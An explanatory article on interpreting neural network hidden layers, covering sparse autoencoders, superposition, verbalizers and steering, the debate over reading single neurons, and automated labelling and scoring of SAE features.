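# Explaining Neural Network Hidden Layers with Sparse Autoencoders and Generative Decoders

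## Hidden layers and the parts of an explanation pipeline

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. The layers between the first and the last are called hidden layers, and each produces a long list of numbers. Training determines how the network computes these numbers, so no programmer decides what each one represents, and a person learns very little by reading them directly. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what these numbers mean and what the network does with them.

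Much of this work uses two kinds of tool. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that rewrites one of these lists as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. A generative decoder, usually a language model, turns the entries or the whole list into something a person can understand, such as a sentence or a picture.

### One sentence through a language model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" as its introductory example. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, correctly continues it with "Austin".

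The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. At this point, the list for "Dallas" is the same in every sentence. The model then processes these lists through a series of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information from one token's position to another's. Without it, the numbers at "is", from which the model must predict the next word, could contain no information about Dallas. The second, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately with a large bank of units called neurons.

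Neither part overwrites its input. Each reads the running list of numbers at a position, computes something, and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream ("vector" just means a list of numbers that one can also picture as an arrow in space). After layer *n* it is a plain sum:

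*h* = *e* + *o*₁ + *o*₂ + … + *o*ₙ

where *e* is the token's embedding and each *o* is what one layer added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "Austin" comes out on top.

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token or, in an image model, for one patch of the picture. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in many of the experiments, the residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide. The nine words of the Dallas prompt would therefore produce more than 36,000 numbers at every layer, and large models have streams several times wider.

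The word "Texas" is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The model may identify the state first and then its capital, or it may have memorised a similar sentence. The output is "Austin" in both cases, so distinguishing between them requires looking at the activations.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious approach, working out what each number tracks, is more promising for neurons inside an MLP than for the residual stream. Layers read from the residual stream and write to it through linear maps, so one could rotate the whole space, rotate the weights to match, and have a model with identical behaviour and different numbers in every slot. There is therefore little reason to expect each number to track something in particular. Each MLP neuron passes through its own nonlinear function, which makes its axis special. Some do line up with something recognisable, such as the neurons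 in image models that detect curves.

Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also cites a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

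The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked the idea out on tiny networks. (They call the concepts "features". SAE researchers use the same word for the entries of an SAE's dictionary, in the hope that the two match.)

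The smallest case has one dimension and two concepts. Suppose the network stores the first concept as a positive number and the second as a negative one, so that at strengths *a* and *b* it holds the single number *a* − *b*. To read the first concept, it takes *a* − *b* and replaces any negative result with zero. To read the second, it does the same with *b* − *a*. If only the first concept is present, at strength 0.8, the readings are 0.8 and 0, which are both correct. If both are present at 0.8, the stored number is 0, so both readings are wrongly 0. The scheme's accuracy therefore depends on how often the two concepts occur together. If they are independent, they occur together in a quarter of inputs when each appears in half of them, but in only one in ten thousand when each appears in one in a hundred.

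Elhage and colleagues observed this in networks trained to represent five synthetic concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the concepts were always present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. Once the concepts became rare enough, it also represented extra ones, despite the interference. In a larger run with 20 concepts and five dimensions, the overlap began with pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions, as in the example above. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles. If those directions don't line up with the neurons' axes, each neuron helps represent many concepts, and its activity looks jumbled.

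It is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged. Superposition also can't be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained models with so few neurons active at a time (in the extreme case just one) that superposition was impossible, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a simple example that has one on/off neuron and four equally likely situations, A to D, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Training favours the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower.

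*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many of the field's groups, still treats it as unsettled whether superposition really occurs in networks or is just a useful way of thinking about them. SAEs depend most on the more modest claim that many concepts lie along directions in activation space. There is decent evidence for this, since simple linear classifiers can often read concepts off activations. In at least some models, though, not all concepts are represented this way.

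### From activation to explanation

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposing it into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. Pipelines that explain activations follow roughly the same steps. Someone runs an input through the target model under study and records an activation. An encoder rewrites the activation as an intermediate code, most often a short list of SAE features with a strength for each. For the Dallas prompt, the list might include a feature for Texas and another for capitals. A generative decoder turns the code into an explanation, which is only a hypothesis until it is tested. Sharkey and colleagues criticize the field for too often treating such hypotheses as conclusions.

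Not every method has all of these parts. Some have no code and give the whole activation to a language model. In a natural language autoencoder, the text itself is the code, because a second model has to rebuild the activation from it.

Unfortunately, the literature uses the word "decoder" for three quite different things:

- The decoder of an SAE is a matrix. Bricken and colleagues write the reconstruction as *x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where *x* is the activation, *b* a constant offset, *f*ᵢ the strength of feature *i* on this input (zero for most features) and *d*ᵢ that feature's direction. The decoder multiplies and adds, and what comes out is another list of numbers.
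- A language model can be the decoder, and then the output is text. In the predictive concept decoders of Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, an encoder keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 concepts at each token of a Llama-3.1-8B activation. A copy of Llama with a small trainable add-on receives those concepts and a question in English, for instance whether the assistant is assuming that the user is a woman, and writes an answer. It never receives the original activation.
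- A diffusion model can be the decoder, and then the output is an image or a new activation. Training mixes a real example *z* with random noise *ε* in the proportion (1 − *t*)*z* + *tε* and teaches a network to estimate the way back. Starting from pure noise and taking many small steps, the network can then produce examples of its own. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained such a model on a billion residual stream activations. What it generates is no easier to read than the original, but it gives researchers a model of what a normal activation looks like.

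Only the language model and the diffusion model are generative decoders. A diffusion model can also be the target of an explanation. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026), a language model answers questions about the activations of an image generator. GPT-3 and its relatives are called "decoder-only" transformers, but the name comes from an older translation design with a separate encoder and is unrelated to explanation.

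### Injection and steering

Injection lets a language model, which normally takes tokens as input, take an activation instead. The model converts each token into a vector called an embedding, so a prompt can include a placeholder token whose embedding is replaced with the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, after scaling the activation by a fixed constant, and the model then generates text as usual. Other methods insert the vector at a later layer or inject the activations of a whole passage at once.

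A verbalizer is a language model that receives a vector and writes about it. Even a copy of the target model may need fine-tuning before it can do this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a copy without fine-tuning wrote nonsense, because it had never been trained with a mid-layer activation in a slot meant for an embedding. They had to fine-tune it on summaries first.

Steering adds a vector to the target model's own activations while it runs, to change what it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the rule

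*h* → *h* + *α* · |*h*| · *Δ* / |*Δ*|

which takes a direction *Δ*, rescales it to *α* times the length of the activation *h*, and adds it. Their example is a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it" and which Claude Opus 4.6 normally finishes with "rabbit". They built a direction leading from a rabbit rhyme to a mouse rhyme and added it at the line break only. At sufficient strength "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. It worked only about half of the time, though, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

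Luo and colleagues observed that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation to have the intended effect. Adding a vector that long can produce an activation far from anything the later layers normally receive, and the model's text then becomes incoherent. In one of their examples, steering with an SAE feature for scientific testing methods made the model repeat "the determination of the method" over and over.

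### What an explanation can be right about

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. One of their examples is a text generator trained on written explanations, whose output will tend to be plausible but is not guaranteed to be faithful. Verbalizers carry the same risk. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows an explanation that attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Anyone can catch this confabulation by checking the text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to spot. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges cannot solve this problem, since people who could already see how the model reasons would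 not need the explanation. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, and want to measure faithfulness by degree, for particular tasks and inputs.

A remaining question is what the explanation should be faithful to. Suppose a verbalizer receives an activation from the Dallas prompt and writes "Texas".

*Does the activation contain it?* The standard way to test whether a concept can be recovered from activations is with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the concept from them. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes pick up correlations, so a probe could detect "Texas" in an activation even if no later layer used that information.

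To find out whether the model uses a feature, one has to intervene on it. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a group of features for Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku and switched on features for California, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that approximates what the MLP layers compute. After the swap, the model answered "Sacramento". It would not have done so if it had only memorised the original sentence, although they also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that operates alongside the two-step route. This example is one of their successes, and they report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

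Even a successful edit can be misleading about how a model normally works. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, discusses a case in which the edited direction mixed two components. One tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, while the other could change the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed a signal from the first to the second, changing the answer by a route that the unedited model never uses. Removing something a model does use may also change nothing if the model has a backup route. The Dallas result looks better supported than a single edit would be, since other interventions are consistent with the same explanation. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the model name other states' capitals, and suppressing the "say a capital" features made it give words that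 were not capitals.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if one can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, so it might recover only the word "Dallas" from the activation and supply "Texas" itself. Its answer would then be true but would reveal nothing about the target model beyond what the prompt already gave away. Detecting this requires a target model and a verbalizer that have learned different facts. If the target had been trained to place Dallas in Oklahoma, a faithful verbalizer would write "Oklahoma", while one relying on its own knowledge would still write "Texas".

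## Splitting activations into features with sparse autoencoders

To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers record activations from one layer of a target model, often a hundred million or more. The SAE's encoder computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*w*ᵢ · (*x* − *b*) + *c*ᵢ)

Here *x* and *b* are again the activation and the constant offset, *w*ᵢ is a list of weights as long as the activation, and *c*ᵢ is one extra number for that feature. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ReLU replaces a negative result with zero. The decoder turns the strengths into a reconstruction *x̂*, using the same sum as before:

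*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Nobody specifies the concepts in advance. Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce a single loss:

|*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction is the reconstruction loss. The rest of the loss is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and *λ* sets its weight. The dictionary has far more features than the activation has numbers, commonly 64 times as many. Without the penalty, an SAE could reconstruct almost anything by mixing thousands of features, and nobody could interpret the result. Training also has to hold each *d*ᵢ at a fixed length. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by doubling the length of every direction and halving every strength, without making the code sparser.

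### A worked example

Suppose each activation has two numbers, the offset is zero, and the dictionary has three directions: *d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (0, 1) and *d*₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) is twice *d*₃.

The simplest encoder would use the directions themselves as weights, giving dot products of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Keeping only the largest gives 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), a perfect reconstruction. Keeping the two largest adds 1.6 × (0, 1) and gives (1.2, 3.2). The second number is twice what it should be because the *d*₃ term already includes the activation's full component of 1.6 along *d*₂.

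This is why the encoder has to learn its own weights. With *w*₂ = (−4/3, 1), the second feature still has strength 1 on *d*₂, but its strength on (1.2, 1.6) is −1.6 + 1.6 = 0. Setting *w*₁ = (1, −3/4) does the same for the first feature. The strengths are now 0, 0 and 2.0, with no double counting. However, because *d*₃ is a sum of positive amounts of *d*₁ and *d*₂, any weights that respond to *d*₃ also respond to *d*₁ or *d*₂, at least when that feature is strong.

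A second code, 1.2 of *d*₁ plus 1.6 of *d*₂, also reconstructs the activation perfectly. Its total strength is 2.8 instead of 2.0, so the code with one feature has the lower L1 penalty. The SAE's loss therefore favours that code, but the target model may well compute with *d*₁ and *d*₂ instead.

### TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka

The L1 penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths, an effect called shrinkage. If a feature's true strength is 2, the loss for an estimate *f* is (2 − *f*)² + *λf*, which is lowest at *f* = 2 − *λ*/2. With *λ* = 0.4, the estimate is 1.8, and a feature with a true strength below 0.2 gets an estimate of zero.

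TopK SAEs drop the penalty and instead keep the *k* largest feature strengths, setting the others to zero. The researcher therefore chooses the number of active features directly, and no penalty shrinks the remaining strengths. Huang and colleagues use this rule with *k* = 16 in their predictive concept decoders. A weakness of the rule is that a comma gets as many features as a difficult technical term. A common fix is to keep the largest strengths across a whole batch of activations, so that the number of active features varies between activations and averages *k*.

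JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature instead. A strength above the threshold passes through unchanged, and one below it becomes zero. An ordinary ReLU can also ignore weak signals if *c*ᵢ is negative, but it then subtracts the same amount from strong ones. For example, *c*ᵢ = −0.5 turns 2.0 into 1.5, while a threshold of 0.5 leaves it at 2.0. The penalty is now on the number of active features. That number changes in jumps and has zero slope between them, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. Training uses a smoothed estimate of the slope near each threshold instead.

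Matryoshka SAEs are designed to keep general features intact as dictionaries get large. Every dog is an animal, so a large SAE can use one fewer active feature by building the "animal" direction into the "dog" feature and switching "animal" off whenever there is a dog. The "animal" feature then means "animal, except dogs", which is hard to guess from a few examples. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activation several times, for instance with only the first thousand features, then with the first four thousand, and then with all of them, and training minimizes the sum of the losses. The early features tend to stay general because they have to work without the later ones. Reconstruction is usually slightly worse than a standard SAE's for the same number of active features.

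### Dead features

Some features are dead, meaning that no input activates them. Gradient descent cannot revive them, because a feature with a strength of zero has no effect on the reconstruction and so gets no gradient from it. A feature can start out dead if its initial weights point away from all the data. It can also die later, when one large update pushes its strength to zero on every input or, in a TopK SAE, when enough other features are always stronger. A dictionary with a million entries may therefore have far fewer that ever become active.

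Bricken and colleagues revived dead features by resampling. At several points in training, they took each feature that had not activated for thousands of steps and pointed it at an activation that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Another method adds a second loss term that trains only the dead features, to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Many SAEs also start with each *w*ᵢ parallel to its *d*ᵢ, so that each feature initially responds to its own direction.

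### Measuring the reconstruction

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares the SAE's error with that of a guess that ignores the input:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

If the activations have a variance of 0.8 and the reconstruction error is 0.24, the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7. Always guessing the mean activation gives an FVE of 0. We can't tell from an FVE of 0.7 whether the missing 30% is noise or something that later layers need, because FVE weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it.

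Researchers therefore also run the target model with the reconstruction in place of the activation and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. They often report this as "loss recovered", a scale on which the original model scores 100% and a model with the activations set to zero scores 0%. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, objected that this scale makes SAEs look much better than they are. In a plausible example from one reply, the loss is 2 for the original model, 3 with the SAE and 13 with zeros, so the SAE recovers 10/11 of the loss, or about 91%. But an increase in loss from 2 to 3 divides the probability that the model assigns to the correct token by about 2.7, on a geometric average.

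Bushnaq preferred to convert the degraded loss into the training compute a model would need to reach it, using the known relation between compute and loss. With the best SAE he knew of, OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with about a tenth of the original compute. He guessed that for most SAEs the fraction was between a hundredth and a tenth. Studying how features in different layers interact requires SAEs at several layers at once, which could degrade the loss further. Leo Gao, who works on SAEs, basically agreed in the replies. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, thought the effect was real and easy to overlook but that SAEs could still be useful. These estimates are more than two years old, and converting a loss into compute requires a scaling curve that is often hard to find.

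### What good scores leave open

Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the target model uses those features because, as Bushnaq points out, the activation's raw numbers already reconstruct it perfectly.

Sparsity narrows the choice of features but doesn't fully determine it. If two concepts always occur together, then according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The L1 penalty even favours merging them. Suppose the directions for "red" and "triangle" are at right angles, and the data contains only red triangles, each with a strength of 1 for both concepts. Using two separate features gives a total penalty of 2, while using one feature along the diagonal gives a penalty of √2, or about 1.4, and reconstructs the data equally well.

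Bushnaq also doubts that a model's features have to form a dictionary. His example is a model that represents a thousand animals in a space of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Some of its circuits use the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others use the size direction, which also applies to houses and economies. One can write the activation as a sum of animals or as a sum of attributes, but a sum of both comes to twice the activation. (The same happens in the small example above, where keeping all three dot products gives (2.4, 3.2).) So an SAE cannot give both kinds of feature the strengths that the model's circuits use. If the dictionary contains only attributes, describing a simple fact about elephants takes fifty connections, and if it contains only animals, describing anything about size takes a thousand.

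A commenter replied that "elephant" is then just a bundle of attributes, and that a good dictionary should contain the attributes. Bushnaq accepted that the attributes could be called the base units, but said that some bundles have circuits of their own, which are very hard to recognise in a diagram made only of attributes. How common this is in real models is an open question, but he expects it to be very common because he sees little reason for different circuits to use the same set of directions.

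### Readable features from untrained networks

People often find an obvious pattern in the inputs that activate a feature, and a language model can label the feature and predict from the label where it will be active. This evidence might seem to answer these doubts.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this requires a trained network. They used the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made several randomized versions of each. In one, they replaced every weight with random noise with the same mean and variance as the original weights. In another, they did the same but kept the original token embeddings. A third was the model before any training. As a control, they ran the trained model but replaced the embedding with new random noise each time a token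 occurred, so that no token had a consistent vector.

They then trained TopK SAEs with *k* = 32 on 100 million tokens of text and sampled 100 features from each. Llama-3.1-70B wrote an explanation for every feature and used it to judge whether the feature was active on the tokens marked in a text. In Pythia-6.9b, the scores on this task for the trained and scrambled models overlapped across the layers, while the control was close to chance. FVE was also much closer between the trained and scrambled models than between either and the control.

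The features of the trained and scrambled models still differed in what they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In the scrambled models it stayed low, and features mostly responded to one token or a few. A random network still produces a recognisable vector for the word "cat", so an SAE can find a "cat" feature whose label is easy to write and scores very well.

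The study therefore casts more doubt on the scores than on SAEs. A high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the model learned, but according to the study, some features of trained models clearly do come from learning. The overlap was also weaker in small models. The scrambled versions of Pythia-70m scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear gap between trained and random one-layer models. Earlier work on chess-playing transformers found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

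Other interpretability methods, including feature attribution, probing and even causal analyses, can also produce plausible explanations of random networks, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that predicted the people's emotions, because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests. The paper recommends comparing every finding with explicit alternatives, which for an SAE would include an SAE trained the same way on a random network.

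### Missed directions and unstable dictionaries

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so it is hard to say how many an SAE misses. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model built so that its MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. An SAE trained on these outputs should recover exactly those vectors. The study compared the SAE with a transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. On average, the transcoder's vectors had a 52.6% higher cosine similarity to the true ones than the SAE's did. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, which means the same direction, so the SAE's average was at most about 0.66, even though the setting seems ideal for it. The SAE receives only the output, so it has no information about how the MLP produced it.

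Dictionaries can also differ from one training run to the next, though the evidence here comes from transcoders. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), many transcoder features are close copies of single MLP neurons, with matching directions and activity. The remaining features varied with the random seed and did not match the MLP's computation to a first approximation. They did represent many interpretable concepts that the neurons lacked, so they weren't just noise. But if a concept has a feature in one run and none in the next, a missing feature is only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

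### The case for reading neurons directly

If much of a transcoder's dictionary copies neurons, the neurons alone may have been enough. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, except that it is exact and the same every time. Researchers gave up on using neurons as features because most of them looked polysemantic.

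In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence. He returned to InceptionV1, the image model with a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, he now thinks this neuron detects a V shape that both share. He retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and data the same, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none.

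He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to neurons that come to respond to neighbouring patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main function and about 7% have two related functions. He acknowledges that these figures depend heavily on what counts as one function and on how far one looks into weak activations.

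The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. With a description, a judge model could tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text, which would be hard if their descriptions were merely plausible.

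In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what each neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel author John the Evangelist, and adds the token "John" in both cases. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

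In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to steer models and to detect harmful text. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Detection with neurons worked better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Replies to the neuron argument

Several replies question how far the sparsity result extends. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit, a 2.9% rise in loss, to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but still more neurons per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That is far too many for anyone to read. The SAEs of Heap and colleagues describe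 an activation with only 32 features, though the comparison is not entirely fair because SAEs tend to lose much more of the model's performance.

inneratom-ai also noted that Tigges and colleagues had left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. Counting it raises the share of neurons kept from about 8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router that sorts tokens between experts. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts the Goodfire results rest on, and whether they would hold for gibberish, jailbreaks or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. An explanation that works only on ordinary text is of limited use for anticipating unusual behaviour.

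The reactions in *Media Monitor* are mostly about scale and significance. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model. Neel Nanda found the work interesting, but it didn't change his views much.

There is also evidence that learned directions reveal features that single neurons miss. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied SAEs to the early layers of InceptionV1, the model Cammarata later re-examined. The SAEs revealed additional curve detectors, which filled gaps in the set known from single neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image model, neurons gave less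 complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

The dispute matters less to researchers who no longer aim for a complete decomposition. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still called SAEs a valuable tool and presented a version that works with averages over a whole conversation turn. But Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from decomposing models into parts towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

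The best argument for keeping SAEs may be that neurons and SAEs often describe different things. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where many features share limited space, but not in MLP neurons, partly because widespread interference would cause too much noise. If that is right, the Goodfire results can hold for neurons while the residual stream remains unreadable without a learned dictionary. The residual stream has no neurons. One could write its activation as the sum of what each earlier neuron added, but that list would be very long and would leave out what the attention layers contributed.

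## Labelling features from the inputs that activate them

Training an SAE does not label its features. To find out what a feature represents, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what those texts have in common. An SAE for a single layer can have 131,000 features, too many to label by hand, so language models write the labels and usually grade them too.

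Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this procedure for neurons in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 read passages in which a GPT-2 neuron was active and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. It then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on each token of other passages. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activity, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a useless explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, sampled 400 of the neurons and found an average score of only 0.16.

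### A pipeline for SAE features

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open version of the procedure for SAEs. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, runs an adapted copy.

The researchers first run the target model on 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature is active and how strongly. The number of features that activate depends on the text. In their largest SAE for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, 15% of the features never activated on the web text, compared with 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data.

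For each feature, they then show 40 passages of 32 tokens to an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B. Brackets mark the active tokens, and a list after each passage gives their strengths. One example in the prompt has passages containing "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", with a strength of 5 for "over" and 9 for "moon". The sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

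The label depends on which passages the explainer sees. One feature responds to "buffer", but also to "buff" and "Buffy". Given only the passages that activated it most strongly, the explainer described the concept of a buffer. A judge using that label distinguished activating passages from non-activating ones with 74% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Given passages sampled across all activation strengths, the explainer included the other words in the label, and accuracy rose to 93%. But for a food feature, the strongest passages gave a good label (89%), while the wider sample gave a vague one about prepositions and articles (54%). On average, the wider sample was slightly better. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human as the explainer barely changed the scores.

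### Four ways to score a label

| Method | What the judge sees | What the judge does | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The label and a passage | Predicts the feature's strength on every token | The label predicts where the feature is strong or weak |
| Detection | The label and several unmarked passages | Picks the passages that activate the feature | The label describes the right kind of passage |
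| Fuzzing | The label and several passages with some tokens marked | Decides whether the marked tokens fit the label | The label describes the right tokens |
| Intervention | Text the target model wrote with and without the feature amplified | Estimates how probable the label is as a description of each text | The label describes the feature's effect on the output |

Detection and fuzzing scores are usually balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on activating passages and accuracy on the others. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B costs about $600 to $700 with either method and at least $3,600 with simulation. Fuzzing scores also agreed best with human ratings of the labels.

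The same label can score very differently under different methods. One feature's label, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. A judge can easily tell a marked web address from other marked text, but simulation requires predicting which part of the address activates the feature. Another label, about verbs that link a subject to more information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The judge recognised a marked "is" as the right kind of token, but without the marks it could not tell which sentences activated the feature.

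For intervention scoring, the target model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature amplified. The score is the average of

ln *p*(label | amplified text) − ln *p*(label | normal text)

If amplifying the feature raised the label's probability from 1% to 5%, that pair would contribute ln 5, or about 1.6. A very strong intervention can make a model produce the same few words on any prompt, which is trivial to describe, so Paulo and colleagues compare only interventions that change the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount. They found that features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some features that look uninterpretable from their inputs have a clear effect on the output. One such feature made the model produce words about reputation.

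### A worked example, and labels that are too broad

In this invented example, a feature responds only to "tight end", a position in American football, and the explainer labels it "American football positions". In a detection test, the judge classifies 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 random ones that do not. It marks 95 of the first group and 4 of the second as matching the label. The accuracies are 95% and 96%, so the balanced accuracy is 95.5%.

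The label is too broad, but the test doesn't detect this because random passages rarely mention football. If the second group is instead 100 passages about quarterbacks and linebackers, the judge might wrongly accept 90 of them. The balanced accuracy is then (95% + 10%)/2 = 52.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Even with the 4% error rate on random passages, most of the passages the judge accepted would be false positives, because most SAE features are active in fewer than one passage in a thousand. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, at most 100 would activate this feature, and the judge would find 95 of them. It would also wrongly accept 4% of the other 99,900, or almost 4,000, so only about one in 43 of the passages it accepted would activate the feature.

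Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, make the test harder by searching for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive. They also replace the single-phrase label with one made of several components, which their explainer refines step by step.

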